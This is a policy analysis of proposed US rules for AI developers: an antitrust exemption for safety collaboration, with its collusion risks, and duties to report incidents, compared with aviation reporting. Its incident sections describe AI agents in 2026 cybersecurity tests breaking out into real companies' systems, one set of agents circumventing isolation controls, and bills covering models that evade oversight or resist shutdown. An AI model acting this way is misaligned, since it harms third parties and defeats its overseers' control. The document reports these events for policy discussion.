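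If negotiators leave the exemption out, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 will expire when the present Congress ends in early January, and supporters will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill has sponsors in both parties, so the change in control won't necessarily stop it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest in AI to create openings for legislation, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

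## Could an antitrust exemption favour the largest developers?

An exemption that only let developers exchange information about threats would probably do little harm to their smaller competitors. Letting the largest developers agree to delay their models is riskier, because companies that slow down together relieve each other of the pressure to compete. The Collaboration Act would allow both, and its safeguards are weaker for delays.

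### Amodei's call for a waiver

Most of the public argument has been about *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12, 2026. It proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones.

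Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei called coordination among companies legally challenging. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

It is unclear how narrow this waiver would be. Miller describes it as permission for competitors to discuss joint limits, while The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes it as permission to agree on them. Permission to agree is broader because an agreement might keep a product off the market, which discussion alone does not do.

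It is also unclear who could grant an exemption. The antitrust agencies can promise not to sue, but according to Mondaq, they cannot create a new statutory exemption. In its January 2025 statement on workers who organise, the FTC was interpreting an existing one. A waiver that protected AI companies from private lawsuits would need an act of Congress.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's reply was three words long. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he did not think his company needed a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

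The reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. On September 15, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of wanting to "lock in our monopoly status and prevent any innovators from challenging us". Josh Hawley, also a Republican senator, said he would never agree to let three or four of the world's most powerful companies collude. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduces Politico's report of their remarks.

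The same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

In his essay, Amodei had preferred regulation to voluntary agreements because regulation also reaches companies that won't cooperate. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his outline, government agencies or authorised third parties could block dangerous models, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

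That answers some of the criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Ferguson's complaint is harder to answer this way, because he distrusts both the regulation and the exemption.

### Warnings draw less opposition than delays

Many of the waiver's critics do not object to companies sharing information about threats. Several antitrust experts told The Indian Express that the agencies' 2014 statement already allows such sharing for cybersecurity. Kanter, the former antitrust chief, also accepts cooperation on security, but according to Mondaq he said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products.

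Opposition to sharing remains. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was asked about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working together against distillation. He wouldn't discuss the case but said the division monitors such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that on September 30 Hawley rejected both an exemption and any further "colluding". He wants companies to pay for damage done by AI agents they designed recklessly. Liability gives each company a reason to be careful even if it doesn't talk to its competitors, but it may also make companies more reluctant to put warnings in writing.

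Supporters of coordination reply that no company will slow down much while its competitors keep going. Felstead's example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

Two companies have since slowed down a little on their own, without an exemption. Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These short delays are poor evidence that a company would accept a year's delay on its own.

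### What smaller developers want

Cohere is the clearest opponent among smaller companies. Its co-founder Aidan Gomez described Amodei's plan to slow development as the latest attempt by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape regulation, and said a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Because he was responding to that plan, his post is weak evidence of what Cohere thinks about exchanging jailbreaks. Cohere also competes with the companies he was criticising.

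PYMNTS reports that other smaller technology companies have doubts, but doesn't name them. There is no readily available statement on the exemption from Mistral or from a start-up that trains its own models, and no survey of smaller developers. Musk supported Amodei's call but did not mention a waiver, and SpaceXAI is not small.

This evidence doesn't show whether smaller developers as a group support or oppose an exemption, and many may not have thought about it. A start-up that rents its model from OpenAI might welcome a joint delay that gave it more time before OpenAI released a competing product, or resent the delay if it needed the better model.

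### Collusion under cover of safety

Companies might collude, as Hawley fears, either by using safety meetings to discuss prices or by agreeing on when to release their models.

Suppose six developers hold a monthly call about jailbreaks. On one call, a participant complains that safety testing has made their company's cheapest subscription unprofitable, and another says all six will have to charge more. As written, the Collaboration Act would not protect this exchange, because its exemption for sharing information excludes prices and price fixing.

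The bill's conditions can be enforced only if someone finds out about a conversation that breaks them. The conditions concern the companies' purpose and what recipients do with the information, so a company could probably meet them without keeping minutes. Requiring a written agenda and a lawyer on each call would cost large companies little, and a start-up could keep copies of its emails instead.

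Agreements on release dates are different, because the bill would expressly permit them if they reduced a covered risk. The companies' notice to the Justice Department would be confidential, so a customer who paid more because of a delayed release might never learn that the companies had agreed to the delay, and so would have no reason to sue. Enforcement would then depend largely on the Attorney General.

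### Standards that entrants cannot afford

A shared safety standard can hurt a small company even if everyone who wrote it sincerely meant to improve safety. Suppose a hypothetical standard requires $4 million of testing for each new model. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, and 40% for a start-up that earns $10 million. If big customers refuse to buy untested models, the start-up has to pay for the testing or lose those customers.

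The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this objection to Amodei's plan as a whole. It argues that only established companies could easily bear the burden, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

One common answer is to apply the rules only to very capable models. Amodei's November outline would let regulators block models above certain capability thresholds, which would leave most start-ups unaffected. The rules would still reach a start-up that was catching up with the largest developers, because it would cross a threshold at about the time it became a serious competitor. Public money for testing might help such a company more than an exemption from testing.

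The Collaboration Act's purpose test would catch companies that wrote a standard to keep others out, but it would do little about a standard written in good faith that is expensive to meet.

A dispute over electrical tubing shows how hard it can be to separate the two. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American non-profit, publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the manufacturer Indian Head wanted the code to allow its plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, which was cheaper to install than steel conduit. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, but the members still had to vote on it at their annual meeting.

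Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

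Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, which is usually legal. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that defence and left the verdict in place.

The Supreme Court accepted that scientists had grounds to worry about toxic fumes from plastic conduit in high-rise fires. Allied would probably still have lost under the Collaboration Act's test, because it could hardly have shown that safety was its exclusive purpose. But the Court's decision came eight years after the vote, and few AI start-ups could wait that long for compensation.

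### Warnings that stay inside the group

Even without an antitrust exemption, the Frontier Model Forum's members already share warnings that outsiders don't receive. The Collaboration Act could widen this gap if members began to tell each other more. Their models would become harder to attack, and some attackers would probably move on to a start-up's model that still had the same flaws.

The exemption would be open to companies of any size. That would help small developers with legal risk but not with access to shared information, since no company would have to reply to a start-up or admit it to an information-sharing group.

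Mondaq advises companies that set up a safety collaboration to adopt safeguards on who can participate and to consider whom they might exclude. The advice is sensible but voluntary. A stronger approach would be for the exemption to cover a closed group only if it sent outsiders a usable defence within, say, 30 days of its members fixing a flaw. Members might then report fewer flaws to avoid the work, so the requirement would need to be easy to meet.

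### Delays that protect the leaders

Suppose developers A and B each plan to spend $900 million on advertising and discounts when their next models come out. If they launch together, each wins about as many customers from the other as it loses. If they agree to wait three months, each can put off the spending and keep its customers, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. Real developers have the same incentive to delay, and it is strongest when they have no other close competitor.

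A delay that binds only developers A and B would help the developers behind them catch up, rather than block innovators as Cruz fears. If developer C is six months behind, a three-month delay halves the gap. C suffers only if A and B can delay C too, for example by persuading the government or a standards body to apply the same limit to everyone. Ferguson's objection to combining regulation with an exemption is therefore stronger than Cruz's objection to the exemption alone. Customers may lose in either case because they wait longer for better models.

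The bill's safeguards protect poorly against this harm. A delay would have no time limit, and once the companies had proved their good faith and purpose, the Attorney General could not stop it on the grounds that it damaged competition, even severely.

Latta's June version would have let the Attorney General or the FTC end the exemption for unreasonably anticompetitive companies. Restoring that power would answer the critics more directly than any of the bill's other safeguards, though companies would be somewhat less certain of keeping the exemption.

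### Narrower designs

Congress or the agencies could choose several narrower or stricter designs, and could combine most of them.

| Design | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance alone | Lawyers could approve routine warnings faster, and no company would gain immunity | States and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| An exemption for information sharing only | Companies could warn each other with more certainty, while joint delays stayed legally risky | Start-ups might still receive no warnings |
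| Open membership on fair terms | Any developer that met published security rules could join | More members means more leaks, and large companies could still dominate |
| Government observers | Companies would find it harder to discuss prices in meetings | Observers would miss private conversations, and companies might speak less freely |
| Public summaries | Customers and competitors would know that a delay existed | A vague or late summary would help nobody |
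| An expiry date | Congress would have to review the exemption | A lapse could interrupt useful sharing |

Guidance is the least drastic option. In March, Felstead suggested in Lawfare that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. That would help most with joint research and testing, where companies have a good case but their lawyers are nervous.

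Open membership needs careful voting rules. The steel companies could pack the 1980 meeting because their recruits only had to join and attend to vote. An AI standards body could let any qualified developer join but give expert panels the final decision or limit each industry's share of the votes.

Government observers would be more independent than evaluators paid by the companies. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and an evaluator with a contract that large may hesitate to embarrass its client. But companies would probably resist giving observers full access to meetings between competitors. Thezvi writes that AI companies have already let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

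Public summaries of delays seem practical. Anthropic announced a six-week postponement and said that no security incident had caused it. Companies that delay together could publish the length of the delay and the general type of danger while keeping the technical details confidential.

An expiry date makes more sense for joint delays than for sharing, because repeated deadlines can make a sharing law unreliable, as the 2015 Act has shown. Congress could make the exemption for sharing permanent, let the exemption for joint delays expire after three years, and limit each delay to 90 days unless the government approved an extension.

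A permanent exemption for sharing information, with delayed warnings to outsiders, is probably the best of these designs for smaller developers. It would protect the exchanges that most critics accept without giving the largest developers new power to hold back products, though Hawley would presumably still oppose it.

If long delays prove necessary, Congress could order them itself. Felstead calls a legal duty to stop at specified capability thresholds the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. It would bind every developer above the threshold, and companies that obeyed it would not need an exemption. Large companies could still influence the rules. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. But a start-up could read a public rule, comment on a draft and challenge it in court.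 It could not easily do any of this with a confidential agreement between two competitors.

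## Would a duty to report incidents reach more developers?

A duty to report would reach some developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, but they would mainly send information rather than receive it. California and the EU already require developers of the largest models to tell an authority about certain serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Several federal proposals would create a national duty. None of these laws or published bills requires the authority to warn other developers promptly. When agents from four developers entered other organisations' systems in 2026, the warning seems to have spread through the news and a shared contractor rather than through a regulator.

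### What happened in 2026

The incidents were discovered during or after tests of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities. In each case, an agent that should have stayed inside a test entered a real organisation's systems.

| Developer | When it happened | When the company knew | Whom it told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 | July 20 | Unclear | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16; OpenAI admitted its role before July 30 |
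| Anthropic | From April | By July 30 | Unclear | July 30 |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July, if the contractor's account is right | Unclear | August |
| Google | May | End of July | Authorities and the three companies affected | September 18 |

OpenAI's dates come from its technical report of August 2026, and Anthropic's from Anadolu Agency's coverage of its disclosure. Anthropic's row covers breaches of three organisations. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

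Google waited longest to tell the public. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google confirmed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal had written about them. By then Google had known for about seven weeks. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) says Google felt it did not have to disclose them publicly. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google reasoned that its safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped by itself in each case.

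That is a fair argument about harm, and Google did tell the companies whose systems Gemini had entered. The argument is weaker when it comes to helping other developers learn from incidents, because anyone planning a similar test would want to know that an agent can mistake a real company for a fictional one, whether or not the agent later stops.

### Did one disclosure lead to others?

Three of the four companies made their disclosures after OpenAI did, and CPO Magazine describes a "cascade" of developers reporting similar problems. The Korea Times says Anthropic discovered its breaches after OpenAI's attack. These reports give the order of events, but they don't show that OpenAI's findings led Anthropic to search its records.

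Anthropic and Meta may have learned of their incidents from Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, instead of from the news about OpenAI. Irregular ran the tests in which Gemini entered the three companies' systems. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Irregular's statement that the same issue had affected other developers and that it told all of them in late July.

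Both could be true. The developers learned of breaches from April and May within about two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, so the announcement probably prompted someone to look. Irregular may have reviewed its old tests after reading about the attack. That is the most likely explanation for the timing, but no public statement confirms it.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face belongs with the others. The Business Times lists OpenAI among the companies whose breaches happened in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the tests that led to the attack as internal. Either OpenAI had a separate breach in a test by Irregular, or the press has merged two events.

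Irregular says it passed on a warning to its clients, and Google's account of when it heard is consistent with that. It is harder to say whether Irregular was quick, because it has not stated when it first knew. It told its clients within weeks if it found the problem in July, but if it noticed something in May, it let them carry on testing for two months.

Like a government testing institute, a shared contractor can spot a failure common to several companies and warn them all, with little antitrust risk. But Irregular warned the developers it considered relevant. A start-up that ran its own tests would not have heard about the failure until the companies spoke publicly.

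### What the law already requires

Three sets of rules apply to large developers, or soon will.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
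| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What other developers receive | An anonymised yearly summary | A yearly report | Nothing by right |

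California's duty to report incidents probably applies to every frontier developer, though lawyers disagree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must report incidents. Mayer Brown (2025) and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee say that every frontier developer must. The broader reading is more likely because the law's text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, sets up the reporting channel for "a frontier developer or a member of the public". The text names large developers only for a separate duty to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

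California's definition of a reportable incident matters more than its deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but according to the committee, that term means a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported an injury from the 2026 incidents, so these parts of the law would not have applied to any of them.

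Another reporting trigger in SB 53 might have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was running an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI has said its agents circumvented controls meant to isolate them, but its lawyers could argue that circumventing a control is not deceiving the developer. The case for a duty to report looks weak for Gemini, because Google says the model believed the companies were part of its test.

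New York's law has a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. Lawmakers have since brought much of the text closer to California's, so a breach that harmed nobody may raise the same doubts under New York's law.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still binds it.

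An agent's attack on another company's servers seems to fall under the five-day deadline. A provider could argue that the Act governs models on the European market, and that an unreleased model being tested in America is not yet on that market. That argument would be harder to make for a model that Europeans were already using.

### What Congress might add

The most comprehensive federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored with four colleagues. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House sent it to committee on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce Department official. The 72 hours would start once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe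 that an incident had occurred.

The 72-hour limit is new. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, allowed 15 days, and that three of the four events the bill counts as critical require no harm. Unlike California's law, the bill would cover any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control.

However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control". OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, which most people would call a loss of control. Google could say that Gemini did what its testers asked, but against the wrong target, and then stopped. Depending on how the term is read, Google would have to report the Gemini breaches to the government within three days or not at all.

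A narrower bill, from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with reporting. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Moran thought a separate bill would have a better chance of bipartisan support. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives developers seven days, but covers far more than the FRONTIER Act:

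- attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- theft of weights, and credible attempts at it
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a model's ability, unprompted, to speed up AI research in ways with serious security implications
- near misses that only luck, or somebody outside the company, prevented from becoming serious

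Moran's bill has an exception for behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in an evaluation, but only if the behaviour gives no indication of how the model would act once released. A test of hacking ability is meant to make a model hack, so a company might argue that the exception covers an agent that hacked a real business by mistake during the test. But an agent that attacks the wrong company in a test might well do the same when working for a customer, so the exception may not apply.

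CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic has also drafted a bill and shown it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Neither account gives a deadline for the developers' own reports.

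OpenAI's October blueprint on cybersecurity covers a wider group. In it, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. Such duties could have prevented some of the 2026 incidents, which a duty to report cannot do. But a company could comply with them without telling anyone else what went wrong.

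In June, OpenAI set out its general approach in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed building a national framework on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised the blueprint for leaving its main terms unclear, including "critical safety incident". As a precedent, it cited the law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of what companies had to report.

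No agreed text from the Senate's negotiations is readily available, so it is unclear whether senators would accept the House's 72-hour deadline, Moran's proposal on near misses, or any reporting duty at all. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that either chamber has passed any of these proposals.

A federal law could also remove duties that already exist. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the earlier House draft could override the state laws on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's override clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules on incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to open its reporting channel, and the summary doesn't explain whether state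 duties would continue in the meantime. Congress should keep those duties in force until the channel opens, because developers could otherwise have nobody to report to for six months.

### Who would have to report?

Smaller developers are mostly exempt, because the thresholds depend on computing power or money. Assuming one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

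The FRONTIER Act adds further duties for richer companies, but its duty to report incidents has no revenue test.

| Proposal | Who would report incidents | Who would probably be left out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nearly all start-ups |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates because their models could pose significant risks | Unknown until the department sets its thresholds |
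| Anthropic's draft, using the thresholds in its June framework | Developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion | Start-ups and most mid-sized developers |

The FRONTIER Act would require a laboratory with billions in funding and no product to report incidents if it had trained a large enough model. SpaceXAI would presumably have to report too. A reporting law is therefore broader than the Forum in at least one useful way, because a company cannot avoid the duty by staying out of an industry group.

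Moran's bill could cover smaller developers. The department could set thresholds by capability, so it could designate a small company whose specialised model was unusually good at designing pathogens. The bill also covers anyone who modifies a model enough to meet a threshold, including by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. A five-person company that removed the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model might therefore have to report what the modified model could do.

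The FRONTIER Act is less clear about fine-tuning. It counts the operations in the original training run together with those in later modifications. Under a literal reading, a start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to report. The drafters probably meant to cover only the company that trained the original model, and they could add a sentence to clarify this.

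Exempting small developers from a duty to report is defensible. A start-up whose model can do little damage would have to spend money on lawyers and would send the government reports that officials don't need. But the start-up can also run agents built on another developer's model, and those agents can enter the wrong company's servers too. The model's developer might learn of this only from a complaint, if at all.

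None of the duties would apply to a testing contractor. For Google, the longest delay before anyone could report the breaches was the roughly two months from May until Irregular told Google at the end of July. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not shorten that delay. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a report, so a contractor could too, but it would risk annoying the clients who pay it. Requiring contractors to tell the developer within, say, three days would be a small addition to any of these bills.

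### Who would hear the lesson?

If Google learned of the Gemini breaches on July 31 and every proposed duty had applied to them, the FRONTIER Act's deadline would have been August 3, Moran's August 7 and California's August 15. All three dates are well before September 18, when the public found out. But the reports would have gone to the government, so other developers would have received nothing on those dates.

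California's office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the office will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. A developer that relied on these summaries could wait many months to learn of a flaw in a common kind of test.

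The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern. The Under Secretary would limit access to the reports to officials who need to know, though state attorneys general could also ask to receive them. Congress and the President would get an anonymised summary by January 1, 2028, and every year after. The summary would have to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or its means of preventing risks, which are probably the details an engineer would want when repairing a test environment.

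Under Moran's bill, reports go to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 30 days, or 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Commerce Department may also share them with other agencies. One clause preserves the department's power to use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. An official could reasonably rely on that clause to warn other developers, but would not have to.

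Congress could fill this gap at little cost by requiring the department to decide, within two weeks of each report, whether other developers face the same danger and, if so, to send them a short description without the reporter's name. The department could send this warning to every developer on a register, including those too small to have a duty to report. Details of working attacks would need stricter controls.

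The Collaboration Act would allow companies to warn each other but would not require them to. A reporting law would require them to tell the government, which could then withhold the information from other developers. A start-up might therefore receive no warning under either law.

### Would a duty to report discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum has warned that reporting duties can discourage voluntary sharing. For example, suppose Forum member A tells member B that agents in a certain kind of test have reached real systems. An engineer at B checks old records and finds that B's agents did the same in March. B now knows enough to believe an incident has occurred, so under the FRONTIER Act it has 72 hours to tell the government, and its lawyers might prefer that the engineer had not checked.

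The seriousness of this problem depends on what a law covers. Most exchanges within the Forum concern jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm is not a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act. Moran's bill is more likely to discourage sharing, because it makes some dangerous capabilities reportable in themselves. If A warned B that a new training method had made its model much better at biology, B might test its own model, find the same capability and have to report it within a week.

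Moran's bill compensates for this by giving companies that report much stronger protection. Nobody could use a report in a lawsuit against the company that filed it, and no government could use it to regulate or punish that company, except to enforce the reporting duty. A victim could still sue but would have to prove its case with other evidence. The published text of the FRONTIER Act's reporting section keeps reports confidential but contains no comparable bar on using them in court.

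The warning also depends on the assumption that companies would share freely if they had no duty to report, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google told the authorities and the affected companies about the Gemini breaches but said nothing publicly for seven weeks, even though there was no clear American reporting duty to discourage it. The Forum's members may have shared information privately during those weeks, but outsiders could not have known.

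### How aviation combines the two

Aviation has run mandatory and confidential reporting side by side for half a century. The confidential system grew out of a case in 1974 in which a safety warning stayed inside one company. That autumn, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. According to NASA's history of its reporting system, the crew told United, and United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

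In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines and licenses pilots, set up a programme to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the following year and still runs the programme.

A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts read it, remove identifying details, and add it to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards to the people who can fix them, and publish a monthly newsletter of lessons. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the pilot, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

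Some reporting in aviation is compulsory. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or the failure of a flight control system. Manufacturers must report specified defects to the Federal Aviation Administration, generally within 24 hours of identifying them.

These duties have not stopped pilots from reporting voluntarily, and NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year. This is good evidence against the claim that a duty to report must drive out voluntary sharing. But the aviation example supports the Forum's narrower argument, since the mandatory and voluntary systems work together because they are separate. The regulator's own programme struggled to win trust, and near misses are reported to NASA, which cannot punish anyone.

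Aviation also has a way of getting the lesson to everyone, which the AI proposals lack. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every American operator of that type to inspect or repair it. A small airline with two aircraft gets the same directive as United, even if it has never reported anything and doesn't belong to any group.

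Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report in July 2026 of agents attacking a company that hosts AI models would immediately have pointed to a handful of developers. Pilots also report mainly to protect their licences, while a developer has to consider customers, shareholders and possible lawsuits, so a promise not to punish it would address only some of its concerns. AI models also differ from each other more than two aircraft of the same type do, so a fix for one may not work for another.

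The incidents of 2026 suggest that a confidential channel would still help when several developers share a problem. Irregular's clients had the same problem in the same tests, and a warning in May could have identified the faulty kind of test without naming any developer. NASA's experience suggests that the body receiving reports should not also impose fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive the reports, write the rules and license the auditors, and the Attorney General could seek penalties. A developer would have little reason to tell the Under Secretary about a near miss it had no duty to report.
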